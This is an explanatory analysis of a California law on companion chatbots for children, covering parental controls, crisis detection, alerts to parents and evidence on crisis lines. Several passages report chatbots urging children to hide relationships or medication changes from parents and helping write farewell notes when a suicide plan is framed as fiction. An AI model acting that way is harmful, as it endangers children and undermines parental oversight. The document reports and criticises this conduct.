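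The law will require operators to "actively promote" parental controls through methods such as reminders, updates and tutorials. Reaching parents is easy when they have a linked account. Otherwise, the operator may have no contact details for the parent and would have to rely on general publicity, or on a message in the child's app that the child has little reason to pass on.

The promotion duty does not depend on results, and operators will not have to report how many parents link an account. *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 17 March, had suggested standardised public reports on matters including how many families use parental controls. The enacted law instead requires operators to test their controls every two years with representative samples of children and parents, which could show whether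 people can find a setting but not how many families use it.

### Manipulative design and secrecy

Operators could undermine parent-only settings by pressing parents to loosen them. Section 21813 therefore bans "dark patterns" in the design of the features and controls that section 21812 requires. A dark pattern is a design choice with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Because the definition depends on effect, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the company meant to manipulate anyone.

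The enacted rule bans dark patterns that prevent people from using the controls, and it also covers designs that leave a control usable but steer people away from it. The June version banned only the first kind. Under the enacted wording, a linking screen that preselects the loosest settings for the parent could violate the rule, as could a prompt that asks a parent every evening to turn on memory or a menu that hides the time limit several pages deep.

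Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging or instructing a child to get around parental controls or hide usage. The committee's summary of the June bill doesn't list this rule, so the Assembly seems to have added it in the same month it removed the alert.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the major chatbot companies about harmful conversations with children. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the letter described parents' reports of chatbots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to hide the relationships from their parents. Another chatbot reportedly told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this at home.

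The new rule would cover the first kind of report, at least where hiding the relationship meant hiding the child's use of the chatbot. It fits the medication case less well, because the child was hiding something other than chatbot use. Other parts of section 21812 would apply to that case, including the rule against discouraging a child from sharing health concerns with a suitable adult.

### An alert or a lock?

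An alert tells a parent about a change the child has already made. If a 13-year-old switches off a time limit, he can keep chatting until his father reads the alert and restores the limit, even if the operator sends it within minutes. A lock prevents the change, and it also protects children who have no linked parent to alert.

For most children, then, the lock is the stronger protection. Its main weakness is that it gives parents no information. A father will not learn that his son has tried four times this week to extend his daily limit, although that might be worth a conversation. A parent without a linked account may not know that the child uses the chatbot at all. The statute's definition of a parental control includes "transparency tools", so operators could choose to offer such reports, but the statute does not require them.

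Many teenagers would welcome the lack of reporting. In its March paper, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that 76% of children's app-store reviews of parental control apps gave them one star, with some children describing the apps as "stalking". People who write reviews are often annoyed, so the figure does not represent children in general. The paper also cites a 2024 report by Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, in which 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade parental supervision. A time limit reveals nothing about a child's conversations, so it should damage trust less than monitoring does.

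An operator could also combine the two approaches by sending the parent a confirmation whenever anyone changes a locked setting. This would help if a child used a parent's account to make the change, because the operator would assume the parent had made it. The June version did not clearly cover that situation, since its alert applied only when the child made the change.

### Children the lock does not reach

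The default settings protect only users whom the operator treats as children. If the operator mistakes a 12-year-old for an adult, none of the settings apply, and an alert would not help either. Shared devices make this mistake more likely. In 2025 Pew Research Center figures cited in the committee's March paper, 60% of parents said their child under 12 used or interacted with a smartphone, most often the parent's own. An operator that admits children must publish how it identifies users who are likely to be under 18. That description should show whether the operator looks for children whom the age signal has missed.

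The daily limit applies to the time "a child user" spends with all the companion chatbots under one operator's control, so an operator that knows two accounts belong to the same child should add their hours together. The statute does not require operators to look for second accounts, and a parent linked to one account may not know about the other.

The limit also applies to each company separately, so a child could spend two hours a day with each of three operators' chatbots without any of them breaking the rule. Some children may move to services with weaker protections, as some Australian teenagers did after their country restricted social media, according to the same paper.

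A child without a linked account is in a better position than any of these, because the default settings still apply in full. However, no parent can block access or choose a stricter limit.

### How many parents will link an account?

The committee's March paper collects figures on parents' use of controls for phones, computers, consoles and social media. It has none for chatbots.

| Control | Reported use | Basis |
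|---|---|---|
| Screen-time controls on smartphones | 47% of parents | National survey, 2025 |
| Controls on desktop computers | 46% of parents | Same survey |
| Controls on game consoles | 35% of parents | Same survey |
| Supervision on Instagram | Under 10% of teen accounts | End of 2022 |
| Monitoring tools on Discord and Snapchat | Under 1% of minors | Company figures, reported in 2024 |

The first three figures come from a survey of parents and children aged 10 to 17 by the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit that works with industry and parents. The committee's paper does not give the number of families surveyed. Parents may also overstate how closely they supervise their children.

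The social media figures are older but probably a better guide to linking. A parent can set up a phone once, but must set up supervision inside apps separately for each service. The paper cites research that teenagers use an average of 40 apps, and quotes the psychologist Jean Twenge, who called setting up the safety controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration".

If parents linked chatbot accounts at the rate they supervised Instagram accounts in 2022, fewer than 10% of child users would have a linked parent. At the Discord and Snapchat rate, fewer than 1% would. The other children would keep the default settings and have no linked parent to notify in a crisis.

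Linking could become more common than this, because under Adam's Law a child who wants more than two hours a day needs a linked parent to allow it. But many children may never reach that limit. According to figures the committee took from a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, about half of teenagers used chatbots and only 11% used them daily, though use has probably grown since then. Children who do reach the limit could also look for another chatbot, which may be easier than persuading a parent.

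There is little evidence that parental controls work, even when parents use them. A 2023 research review by Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, quoted in the committee's paper, found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after their parents began using controls, and that study reported no effect. Most of the other research relied on parents' impressions and had mixed results. These findings concern tools that parents set up themselves, so they are weak evidence about restrictions that apply to every child by default.

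The case for protective defaults rests more on who would go unprotected without them. The committee's staff argued that optional controls favour parents with more time, money and confidence with technology, while parents who work several jobs or speak limited English are less likely to set them up. Adam's Law largely solves this problem for memory, notifications and time limits, since those protections will not require a parent to do anything, but not for notices in an imminent crisis, which still depend on linking.

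## How can an operator tell that a child is in imminent danger?

An operator cannot be certain that a child is in imminent danger, and Adam's Law does not specify how to assess the danger. Operators use software to flag worrying conversations, and employees may check the results. Recent chatbots mostly respond well to a user in obvious crisis, but they are less reliable when the signs are ambiguous. Testers posing as teenagers also found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents often failed to arrive. Few children who use a chatbot are in imminent danger, so even a very accurate system could produce many more false alerts than true ones.

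### From a message to an alert

Detection usually begins with a classifier, a program that scores how likely text is to belong to a category, such as messages from a user at risk of suicide. It can score each message separately or the whole conversation together. Single messages are quick to score but easy to misclassify, since "I can't do this any more" could be about a maths problem. Scoring the whole conversation adds context but takes more computing power, and one alarming sentence may barely change the score of a long chat about homework.

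The operator then chooses a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the children who are in danger but also flags more who are not. An employee may read the conversation and judge whether the danger is real before the operator contacts a parent or offers a helpline. In October 2025, OpenAI described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and human reviewers who help identify harmful material.

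The chatbot's reply does not depend on this chain. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer US users who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line. A chatbot could give a child a good referral while the classifier scores the conversation below the threshold, and nobody at the company would know. Tests of a chatbot's replies are therefore weak evidence of whether a parent would get an alert.

A warning could also come from outside the conversation. Adam's Law will require operators to have a public mechanism for third parties to report incidents involving a child safety risk. A friend who has seen a screenshot might use it, and the report could be more convincing than any score. The statute does not specify how quickly the operator must read these reports.

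### Which statements could be "credible and imminent"?

In ordinary English, a threat is credible if there is good reason to believe it and imminent if it is about to happen. The table applies those meanings to invented statements.

| What the child expresses | Invented example | Could it meet the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | "This homework is killing me" | No |
| Suicidal thoughts | "Sometimes I wish I weren't here" | Not usually, though the child should get a referral |
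| A plan | "I've decided how I would do it" | Possibly, depending on when the child means to act |
| Imminent intent | "I'm going to end my life tonight" | Yes, unless the context shows that it is, say, a line from a play |

A plan with no date is the hardest case because the operator cannot know whether the child means to act tomorrow or never, and the child may not answer honestly if asked. If the child has also started saying goodbye to people, the operator could reasonably treat the threat as imminent.

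A child's state can also change within an evening. According to the findings in AB 1988, Assemblymember Pellerin's bill on crisis expressions, moments of suicidal intent often involve acute distress "rather than sustained or fixed intent" (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026). A classifier that scored a conversation as low-risk would therefore need to score it again later that evening.

The threshold in Adam's Law may be lower than it appears because it covers self-harm as well as suicide. A girl who regularly hurts herself and writes that she will do so after school has made a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, even if she does not want to die. Self-harm is much more common among teenagers than attempted suicide, so an operator that applied the threshold literally would have to act far more often than one that looked only for children whose lives were in danger.

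### Does the operator have to look?

GovBuddy's copy of the enacted text contains no express duty to monitor conversations. An operator has to act on an imminent threat only once it "determines" that there is one, so an operator that did not monitor conversations might argue that it never made that determination.

This argument is weak because the law requires the operator to implement its crisis procedure, and an operator has hardly done so if it has no way of ever reaching one of the steps. The warning to linked children also refers to what the chatbot "detects". SB 243 already requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, which an operator can't make without some way of recognising them. According to *AB 1988* (2026), a bill analysis by the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, a state licensing board, the annual reports under SB 243 must also describe the operator's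 protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation.

It is harder to say how well an operator must detect danger, because Adam's Law sets no minimum accuracy. A list of forbidden words is a detection system of a sort, even though it would flag a joke about homework and miss a child who used slang. An operator could also set its threshold so high that it almost never determined that a threat existed, but this would be hard to defend if its own tests had shown how many children it was missing.

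The operator's risk assessment might reveal such tests. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator will have to summarise its evaluations of each covered harm, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any evaluations of its own. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. However, a covered harm is one "caused by the child's use" of the chatbot. An operator could argue that the assessment need not cover its failure to notice a crisis that began at school, so the law does not clearly require it to measure how often its classifier misses such a crisis.

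It is also unclear whether a person or an automated system makes the determination. If a score above the threshold is enough, the duty to act arises within seconds and applies to false alerts too. If a determination requires human judgement, the duty begins only after someone has read the conversation. The operator writes the procedure, so presumably it may choose either.

That choice affects how soon a parent is notified. The operator must send a notice "as soon as practicable", but this deadline seems to run from the operator's determination, not from the child's message. On a literal reading, an operator could leave a conversation in a review queue for two days without missing the deadline. A court might well refuse to let an operator benefit from its own delay.

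OpenAI did not at first search conversations for signs of self-harm, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Its investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

### How common is suicidal talk with chatbots?

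OpenAI's most recent estimate dates from October 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users expressed suicidal intent in a given week, though OpenAI's own description was broader and covered "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that the estimate came to about 1.2 million people.

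OpenAI was reporting more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the share had stayed the same, the number would have risen to about 1.5 million a week. But newer models, new users and a different mix of ages could have changed the share.

The estimate covers users of every age, so it is only a rough guide to children, many of whom use AI chatbots. In a 2026 survey by the same institute, part of Common Sense Media, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used one.

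OpenAI also described these conversations as extremely rare and challenging to measure, according to TechBriefly (2025). When cases are rare, even a small error rate can distort the count. If OpenAI used an automated tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, false alarms would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. The estimate also can't include people who are in danger but never mention it to the chatbot.

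Planning or intent doesn't amount to imminent danger either. Some people think about suicide for months, and a message about a plan may describe one from last year. So probably well below 0.15% of child users would meet the threshold in Adam's Law in a given week because of suicide risk. Including self-harm could raise that share again.

### How well do chatbots recognise the risk?

Most published figures measure the quality of a chatbot's replies. In OpenAI's tests of October 2025, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, Dawn reported, up from 77% for the previous version, according to TechBriefly. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o in a sample of 630, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The improvement is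 substantial, but OpenAI was grading its own product against its own standard, and the updated version still fell short in about one conversation in eleven.

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a much larger outside test on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The conversations used 157 simulated users, many designed as difficult cases, and covered psychosis and mania as well as suicide. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

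The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support far more often than older models had. They did worse when the danger was less obvious. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes. A teenager who presents a plan as fiction might therefore get help with the writing instead of the referral that stating the plan directly would have brought.

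Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the versions that developers build on. Apart from showing banners that list sources of help, the apps were not generally safer. This helps in judging the figures above, because most outside tests use the developer versions. But simulated users may not write like real people, especially a frightened 13-year-old. Testing replies also does not measure whether a company would have alerted anyone.

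The Youth AI Safety Institute tested alerts by running more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, some in July and early August 2026 and the rest after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features and safeguards for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

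*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes one of these tests, in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. Another tester continued for 30 minutes and wrote about needing to make a plan to end it. Even an hour of such talk did not trigger an alert.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two in 450 is not a detection rate, because several prompts can belong to one conversation and some may not have warranted an alert. Some of the missed conversations might not have met the threshold in Adam's Law. A child who says she needs to make a plan is in serious trouble, but she has not said that she will act soon. The tester who talked about hurting herself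 again comes closer to meeting the threshold.

The institute's referral figure is easier to interpret and more worrying. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted, across several mental health conditions. This does not contradict the 91% figure, because the institute's prompts and standards differed from OpenAI's, but it is a poor result for a product with extra safeguards for teenagers. A missed referral also matters more under the law than a missed alert, because the duty to refer applies whether or not the threat is imminent.

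These results deserve some caution because the sample was small, at a dozen or so accounts, and Common Sense Media has campaigned for stricter chatbot laws. The Youth AI Safety Institute also takes money from industry, including from makers of some products it evaluates, although it says it has full editorial independence. OpenAI could easily rebut the institute's findings on alerts by publishing how many alerts it sends and how many it misses. In August, before the tests, the institute said it did not know how often alerts fail or how long they take to reach parents.

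A detection system for children also fails if it does not recognise the user as a child. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version over many days of testing.

### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

OpenAI had acknowledged before October 2025 that its safeguards were weaker in long conversations, according to TechBriefly. A language model's next reply depends on all the text so far, so a long exchange in which the chatbot has already agreed with a despairing user may make it more likely to agree again.

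To test GPT-5 for this problem, OpenAI wrote long conversations based on real-world scenarios chosen because they were likely to cause failures. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI estimated its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. How good that result is depends on whether OpenAI counted conversations or replies. A 5% failure rate per conversation would be good, but if each reply has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one.

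Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides, so they are weak evidence about a teenager who has talked to a chatbot every night for months. OpenAI has said it is developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI tries to address this by giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of relevant earlier context. It reports that the summaries improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The exemption for safety information in Adam's Law should permit such summaries even when a child's memory setting is off.

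The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. Factual errors can affect alerts. If a girl asks how to support a suicidal friend and the summary records her as suicidal, the mistake could raise her score in every later conversation. Relying heavily on history can also make the system miss an emergency, as the institute's new accounts suggest, because a child in crisis during their first conversation with a chatbot has no history for the system to use.

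### An example: one million children

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 child users and 500 of them are in imminent danger in a given week. Its classifier flags 90% of the children in danger and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true alerts and remove 95% of the false ones. These numbers, and those for the stricter threshold in the last row, are assumptions.

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Children in danger missed |
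|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 450 | About 5,000 | 8% | 50 |
| Classifier, then human review | 405 | About 250 | 62% | 95 |
| Classifier with a stricter threshold (flags 70% of those in danger and 0.1% of the others) | 350 | About 1,000 | 26% | 150 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 200 of the children who are safe, but there are 999,500 of those children, so it produces about 5,000 false alerts. Only 8% of its alerts are right because so few children are in danger. The example assumes 500 such children, or 0.05% of users, which is a third of the share in OpenAI's estimate for planning or intent.

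Human review removes most of the false alerts but misses 45 more children. In this example, it beats the stricter threshold on every measure in the last three columns. However, it is slower and needs more staff. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each conversation, about 5,450 alerts take some 900 hours a week, the work of 23 full-time employees. An average of 32 alerts would arrive every hour, day and night, so five or six people would need to be on duty at all times. With only three, the queue would grow by about 14 conversations an hour, and some of the 450 children in danger would be waiting in it.

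Such backlogs are plausible. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

A company that advertises a 0.5% error rate tells the public very little unless it also explains what it counted, such as children or messages. The example assumes that the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of children in a week. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.5% of messages, and each child sent 100 messages a week, it would produce about 500,000 false flags a week.

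The reviewers may also be less accurate than assumed. They read text from a stranger and usually cannot ask questions. The operator may never learn whether they were right, because a child who is alive a week later may still have been in danger. This makes actual error rates hard to measure.

An operator could show the direct helpline connection as soon as the classifier flags a conversation, and keep human review for the decision to notify a parent. In the example, 450 of the 500 children in danger would then get the connection without waiting, and about 5,000 others would see a button they did not need, which seems a minor drawback.

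### AB 1988: a definition and a pause

Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's AB 1988 would have answered several questions that Adam's Law leaves open. It would have expressly required operators to run a system for monitoring and detecting "credible crisis expressions" from users of any age. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), operators would have had to judge these expressions from context and could not have relied on keywords alone.

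The bill set a lower threshold than Adam's Law because it included a "desire" to harm oneself as well as an intent. A wish to die would have been enough, even if the user had no plan or date in mind. The definition also covered threats to other people, which the crisis procedure in Adam's Law does not.

After the first such statement, the chatbot had to warn the user immediately, encourage them to seek human support and display 988. A second statement within 72 hours triggered the pause for human review, and the moderator had to record the reasons for their decision. The original version, which Pellerin amended on 14 April 2026, required only an automatic 20-minute pause, with no human review.

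Waiting for a second statement should reduce false alerts, but a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes. A teenager who jokes darkly or is writing a sad novel will set it off again and again. The reduction should therefore be smaller than if mistakes were independent, in which case a 0.5% error rate would fall to 0.0025% for two mistakes about the same user, or 25 people in a million. The rule also did not require a minimum gap between the two statements, so a user who wrote "I want to die" and then "I mean it" could have lost access to the chatbot within a minute.

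Pellerin argued that "every minute matters" when someone signals that they may harm themselves, yet Pellerin's bill, AB 1988, set no deadline for the review. Staff of the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences asked Pellerin's office about a possible time limit, the evidence for the 72-hour period, and whether moderators should have training in suicide response. A board committee nevertheless recommended supporting the bill. A time limit mattered because a slow review would have left a person in crisis with a chatbot that no longer replied. That could push them towards a helpline, as the bill's supporters hoped, or leave them more alone. Under Adam's Law, the child does not see the review and can keep chatting however long it takes.

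AB 1988 would also have produced better data. Operators would have had to record every credible crisis expression they detected, the length of each pause and any action they took, and report all this to the Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 2028. But the reports would have left out any crisis expressions the systems missed.

The bill reached the Senate on 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). Pellerin then cancelled three committee hearings in June, the last on 26 June, and GovBuddy's record of 3 July shows the bill still in the Senate. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so AB 1988 is almost certainly dead, and reviving the idea would take a new bill.

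## Does alerting a parent or offering a helpline protect the child?

Either can help, but neither protects every child. Most people who contact a crisis line say it helped them, yet many who see a referral to one never contact it. A parent can stay with the child, remove dangers from the home and arrange care, even if the child would never have asked for help. However, a child who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some parents are the source of the danger. For most children in imminent danger, an operator would probably do best to offer the helpline at once and notify a parent.

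### What each route can do

A helpline lets the child talk to a trained counsellor at any hour. The counsellor listens, asks about suicidal thoughts and helps the child plan how to stay safe. But the counsellor is not with the child, who has to make contact and can hang up at any moment.

An alert can reach a parent without the child's cooperation, but its effect depends on the parent seeing it, believing it and knowing what to do. A parent on a night shift may not read it for hours, and one who responds with anger may make things worse. The operator could make the alert more likely to help by telling parents to stay with the child and to call 988, which also takes calls from people worried about someone else.

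### Do crisis lines help young people?

The most encouraging evidence is that fewer young people died by suicide than projected after the 988 helpline number replaced a ten-digit one in July 2022. Researchers led by Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School estimated how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide by the end of 2024 without the change, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that they counted 35,529 deaths, 11% fewer than the 39,901 they had projected.

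Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where 988 calls grew most, and 10.6% below it where they grew least. One would expect such a gap if 988 saved lives. But 10.6% is also a large difference, so something else may have reduced deaths everywhere, or the projection may have been too high. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that states with more 988 use may also invest more in suicide prevention generally.

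HMP Global, a healthcare events and education company, reports that the researchers also found no similar fall among Americans over 65, who are less likely to use the hotline, or in England, which has no comparable one. So 988 probably saved some of these lives, though the study cannot show how many. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps* (2026) overstates this by saying the research "makes clear" that connecting to 988 reduces the risk of suicide. The study is also weak evidence about 13-year-olds, because the fall was among people aged 15 to 34, most of whom are adults.

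Other studies are based on users' own accounts. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 437 adults who had called the Lifeline while suicidal in 2020 and 2021. It also summarises earlier research on chat and text services.

| Service | Users who found it helpful | Suicidal thoughts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
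| Lifeline telephone calls | 98% of the suicidal adults interviewed | 41% had them again by the interview, on average 13 days later |
| Lifeline online chat | Two-thirds of suicidal users | Nearly half felt less suicidal by the end |
| Crisis Text Line, a separate US service | Nearly 90% of all users | Nearly half of suicidal users felt less suicidal by the end |

In the telephone study, 88% also said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, at least to some extent. These answers probably overstate the Lifeline's benefit, because counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services, interviewers could not reach 141 of the people selected, and the study could not include callers who had died. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many callers would have survived without the call.

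The chat and text results are more relevant to a child who is already typing to a chatbot. Under-18s reported better outcomes from Lifeline chat than older users did, and younger users of Crisis Text Line were more likely to find the conversation helpful. Still, more than half of suicidal users did not feel less suicidal by the end of the conversation. Texters with severe depression, anxiety or isolation reported worse results than others, and a child in imminent danger may well be in that group.

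*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal people, excluding under-18s. Telephone and text crisis services consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts, mostly over short periods. The review called for more randomised trials where feasible. Such trials are often not feasible because a crisis line can hardly turn callers away to create a control group. For children, *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* found high satisfaction among suicidal users of krisenchat, a German messaging service, but did not follow them up.

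A crisis line also helps only if someone answers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 988's answer rates had increased for calls, but that answer rates and waiting times for texts and chats had fluctuated. The federal agency in charge wanted local centres to answer more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026. An operator that tells children to text 988 should therefore check how long those children wait, because a child used to a chatbot's instant replies may not wait long for a person.

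### Will the child use the helpline?

Research with adults and older teenagers suggests that alerting a parent or offering a helpline often does not protect the child. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70% of those who complete the test have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

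The researchers ran a randomised trial with 1,222 people aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the helpline. Half received a message that addressed their own reason for hesitating, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The others received general advice. Everyone who reached the end saw a button to leave and a button to go to the helpline.

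The tailored message did not significantly change what people did next. In that group, 33% chose the helpline, compared with 36% in the other. The message did make people say they were more likely to get in touch later. About a third of a reluctant group pressed the button, which is the more useful result for chatbot design. Counting the 450 people who dropped out as not pressing it lowers the share to 22%, still more than double the usual rate.

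This lends some support to the direct connection that Adam's Law describes over a telephone number alone. The trial is only loosely comparable, because its participants had volunteered for a study and it did not test the button against a page without one. The participants were also already on a suicide prevention website, whereas a child may have opened a chatbot to avoid such sites. However, younger participants were more likely than older ones to press the button.

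People who take a crisis to a chatbot may be especially hard to redirect. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) studied people who had done this and found that they were willing to accept help but overwhelmingly wary of the human services available. One respondent complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. In all, 16% of respondents went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers counted this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, though they would have preferred a more positive step.

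*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, so a lack of services does not explain why they turned to a chatbot. Their most common reason was not wanting to burden other people. The more severe their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. If suicidal teenagers feel the same way, those in most need of help will be the least likely to press the helpline button.

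*Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* estimates that 1.6% of the US population contacted 988 in 2024. *Evaluating the Experience of Teen-to-Teen Crisis Line Volunteers* cites a federal survey in which 22% of high school students had thought about suicide in the past year and 10% had attempted it. Even if teenagers used 988 at several times the average rate, most suicidal students would never have contacted it.

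A chatbot can do more than show a helpline number once. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used clinical guidelines and expert consensus to list good responses to someone who refuses help. The chatbot should name specific sources of help, admit its own limits, ask what is stopping the person from seeking help, and persist more when the disclosure is more serious. Asking about obstacles seems particularly worthwhile with a child. In the Dutch trial, the most common obstacle was the belief that one's problems were not serious enough, and a chatbot could correct that belief in a sentence.

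### What a parent can add

A parent who lives with the child can keep watching after a helpline call ends, and can act if suicidal thoughts return. Four in ten of the callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed had such thoughts again within weeks.

A parent can also make the home safer by restricting access to dangerous means, while a counsellor on the telephone can only ask the child to do so. Spahn and colleagues excluded these restrictions from their review because, they wrote, robust evidence for them already exists. They class them as changes to a person's surroundings, so much of that evidence probably concerns public safety measures more than parents searching a bedroom, but the principle should also apply at home.

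A parent can also help a child get treatment by making the appointment, paying for it and driving the child there. In one earlier study in the same review, only 44% of callers whom the Lifeline had referred to mental health care used it. The obstacles included cost, the way services were organised and the callers' own attitudes. A 14-year-old faces all of these and usually has no money or car.

Getting a child into treatment does not guarantee recovery. The review *Suicide Prevention in Youth* found that none of the treatments tested in the recent large randomised trials it covered reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts among young people overall. Some may still help particular patients. For instance, a mobile app called BRITE did not lower the risk of a suicide attempt across the whole group, but it helped those who had recently attempted suicide.

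This evidence supports alerts only indirectly. It shows why an informed parent could be useful, but not that a message from a chatbot company would lead a parent to help. The parent may mistake the message for a scam, or demand an explanation from a child who then denies everything. Operators that send alerts could learn a lot by asking parents a few weeks later what they did and whether the child got care.

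### Would children stop confiding?

The main objection to alerts is that children will say less if they expect a parent to be told. If a child says nothing, no alert goes out and the child isn't referred to a helpline.

Some research on crisis services supports this objection. Suicide.ca, Quebec's online suicide prevention service, asked people who wanted to chat with a counsellor five questions about their suicidal thoughts, and only 4% dropped out. It then asked for a first name or an alias, and only 47% answered, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*. The name was the last question, so some people may have run out of patience, but it is striking that so many answered questions about their suicidal thoughts and then didn't give even an alias.

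*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* reports similar attitudes from interviews with 39 young American adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Anonymity drew them to text services, and they saw losing it during a conversation as a danger. Fear of exposure was a less common obstacle in the Dutch trial, where 11% of participants said they were scared people would find out. The participants in these studies were all 16 or over, and most were adults. A 13-year-old who depends on her parents for almost everything might be more afraid of their reaction, or might secretly hope they find out.

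A rough calculation shows how much good alerts must add to offset the children who stay silent because of them. Suppose a helpline offer does one unit of good for each of 100 children in danger, and the prospect of an alert leads 20 of them to say nothing. The other 80 must then get 1.25 units each to make up the loss, so the alert must add a quarter of the helpline's benefit. If 50 said nothing, the alert would have to add as much good as the helpline offer does. Since so many people ignore referrals, an alert could plausibly do enough good in the first case and perhaps in the second. The calculation assumes that alerts never do harm, which is false for some families.

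Adam's Law handles this trade-off badly in one respect. Even an operator that uses only the helpline must give linked children the warning about parental alerts. That warning could frighten children into silence, yet the operator would never send the alerts that might have justified that risk.

Therapists face the same conflict. *Youth Mental Health Education And Suicide Prevention*, a Colorado General Assembly bill summary, describes one compromise. A therapist may tell a parent about a minor's therapy if the minor consents, unless telling the parent would be inappropriate or harm the treatment. The therapist may tell a parent without consent if the minor seems unable to manage their own care. In both cases, the therapist must first talk with the minor about why involving a parent matters. The summary deals separately with minors who communicate a "clear and imminent threat" of suicide.

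Adam's Law similarly reserves its alert for an imminent threat. It requires operators to tell the child that a parent is being alerted, but not to talk with the child first. An operator could add that conversation by having the chatbot explain why a parent should be involved and offer to help the child write the first message to the parent. Writing that message would give the child some control over what the parent learns.

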